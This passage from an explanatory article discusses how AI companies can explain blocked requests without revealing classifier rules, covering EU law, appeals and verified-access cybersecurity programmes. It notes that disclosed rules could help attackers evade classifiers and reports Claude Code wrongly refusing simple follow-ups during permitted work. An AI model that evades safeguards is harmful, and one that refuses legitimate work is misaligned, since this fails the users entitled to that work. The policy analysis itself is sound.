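That omission can hurt an honest user. PiunikaWeb reported that earlier parts of a conversation could cause Claude Code to reject even a simple follow-up question, so researchers had to start over. If they had known which passage was responsible, they could have removed or clarified it, but an attacker could use the same information just as well.

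The category is much safer to disclose. If a company sorts blocks into eight categories, naming one gives the user at most three bits of information, and someone who has just asked about malware could have guessed it. Along with the category, the company can disclose whether a person or a machine made the decision, what the consequences are and how to challenge it, without revealing the parcel group's six-language routine.

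### European law and appeals

Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires a service that stores information for its users to give reasons when it removes their content or suspends their account for breaking the law or its terms. The service has to identify the rule and the facts it relied on, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision. The reasons need only be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances, and the service should name the person who reported the user only where strictly necessary.

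Online platforms, except small ones, must also accept complaints for at least six months and may not decide them by automation alone. Users can take a dispute to a certified outside body. The Act also requires most services it covers to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation, which helps outsiders assess it without revealing any rule.

Legislators had social networks and marketplaces in mind, and how far the Act covers a private conversation with a chatbot is unsettled. Its wording applies more clearly to closing a user's account than to blocking an answer.

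European data protection law offers another way to handle the conflict, by letting a regulator or court examine the secret without publishing it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person affected was entitled to a meaningful explanation of how the system had used her data. If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must give that part to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. But the right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so a single blocked message would rarely qualify.

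Anthropic and OpenAI both let users appeal account closures. Appeals also help the company. When misuse is rare, most flagged users may be innocent, and a successful appeal gives the company a harmless example that its classifier got wrong.

The parcel group can also appeal, so a reviewer who explains a decision in detail could reveal the pattern. But the reviewer can correct a mistake without discussing the pattern. If the rule blocks a real courier, the company could ask the courier for proof that its business exists and restore the account without mentioning languages.

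### Identifying the user instead of revealing the rule

In a verified-access programme, a company checks in advance who users are and what work they do, then relaxes some of its safeguards for them without revealing what its classifiers detect. This also addresses the problem that anyone can claim to be authorised, because the company relies on evidence it can check.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026:

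| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, responding to intrusions, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack testing and developing tools for it | Organisations | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

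Individuals must have a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number, and Red Team applicants also need evidence such as a testing accreditation or public research. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden at every level. Approval doesn't relax safeguards in other fields such as biology.

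A verified account would be valuable to a thief, and attackers already steal access keys. Anthropic therefore requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026. At the higher levels, organisations must also run background checks and limit access to 75 or 25 approved users, depending on the level.

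OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 it restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026).

### Delay, privacy and exclusion

A two-day wait is long for someone with an intruder in their network. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, while Helton waited a few days. These are individual reports, and Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews are taking more than two weeks because of high demand. To partly offset the delay, it gives applicants any lower level they qualify for while it considers the rest. Defenders would still be wise to apply before an emergency.

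Privacy is harder to protect, because Anthropic normally requires everyone in the programme to let it keep their data to look for misuse, and a security team's conversations may describe unrepaired flaws or a client's stolen files. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form from April 2026, excluded organisations whose agreements prevented Anthropic from keeping their data. Anthropic now admits some of them if they already have an exemption for its most capable models, and it plans to let eligible organisations store the data on cloud systems they control.

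Verification also favours established professionals. Users on the free plan can't apply, and individuals can't get more than Defense Access, however skilled they are. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and recent evidence of its work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government, which may discourage a foreign grid operator from applying.

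The companies reply that they have tried to keep defensive work widely available. OpenAI built its cybersecurity plan around "democratizing access" to defensive tools for trusted users. Anthropic accepts independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and bug bounty hunters. The students in Campbell and colleagues' study could presumably apply for Defense Access too, through their universities or with a paid account and an ID.

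Anthropic warns that verified users may still be blocked during permitted work, and it can withdraw their access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence, but Anthropic decides that application too.
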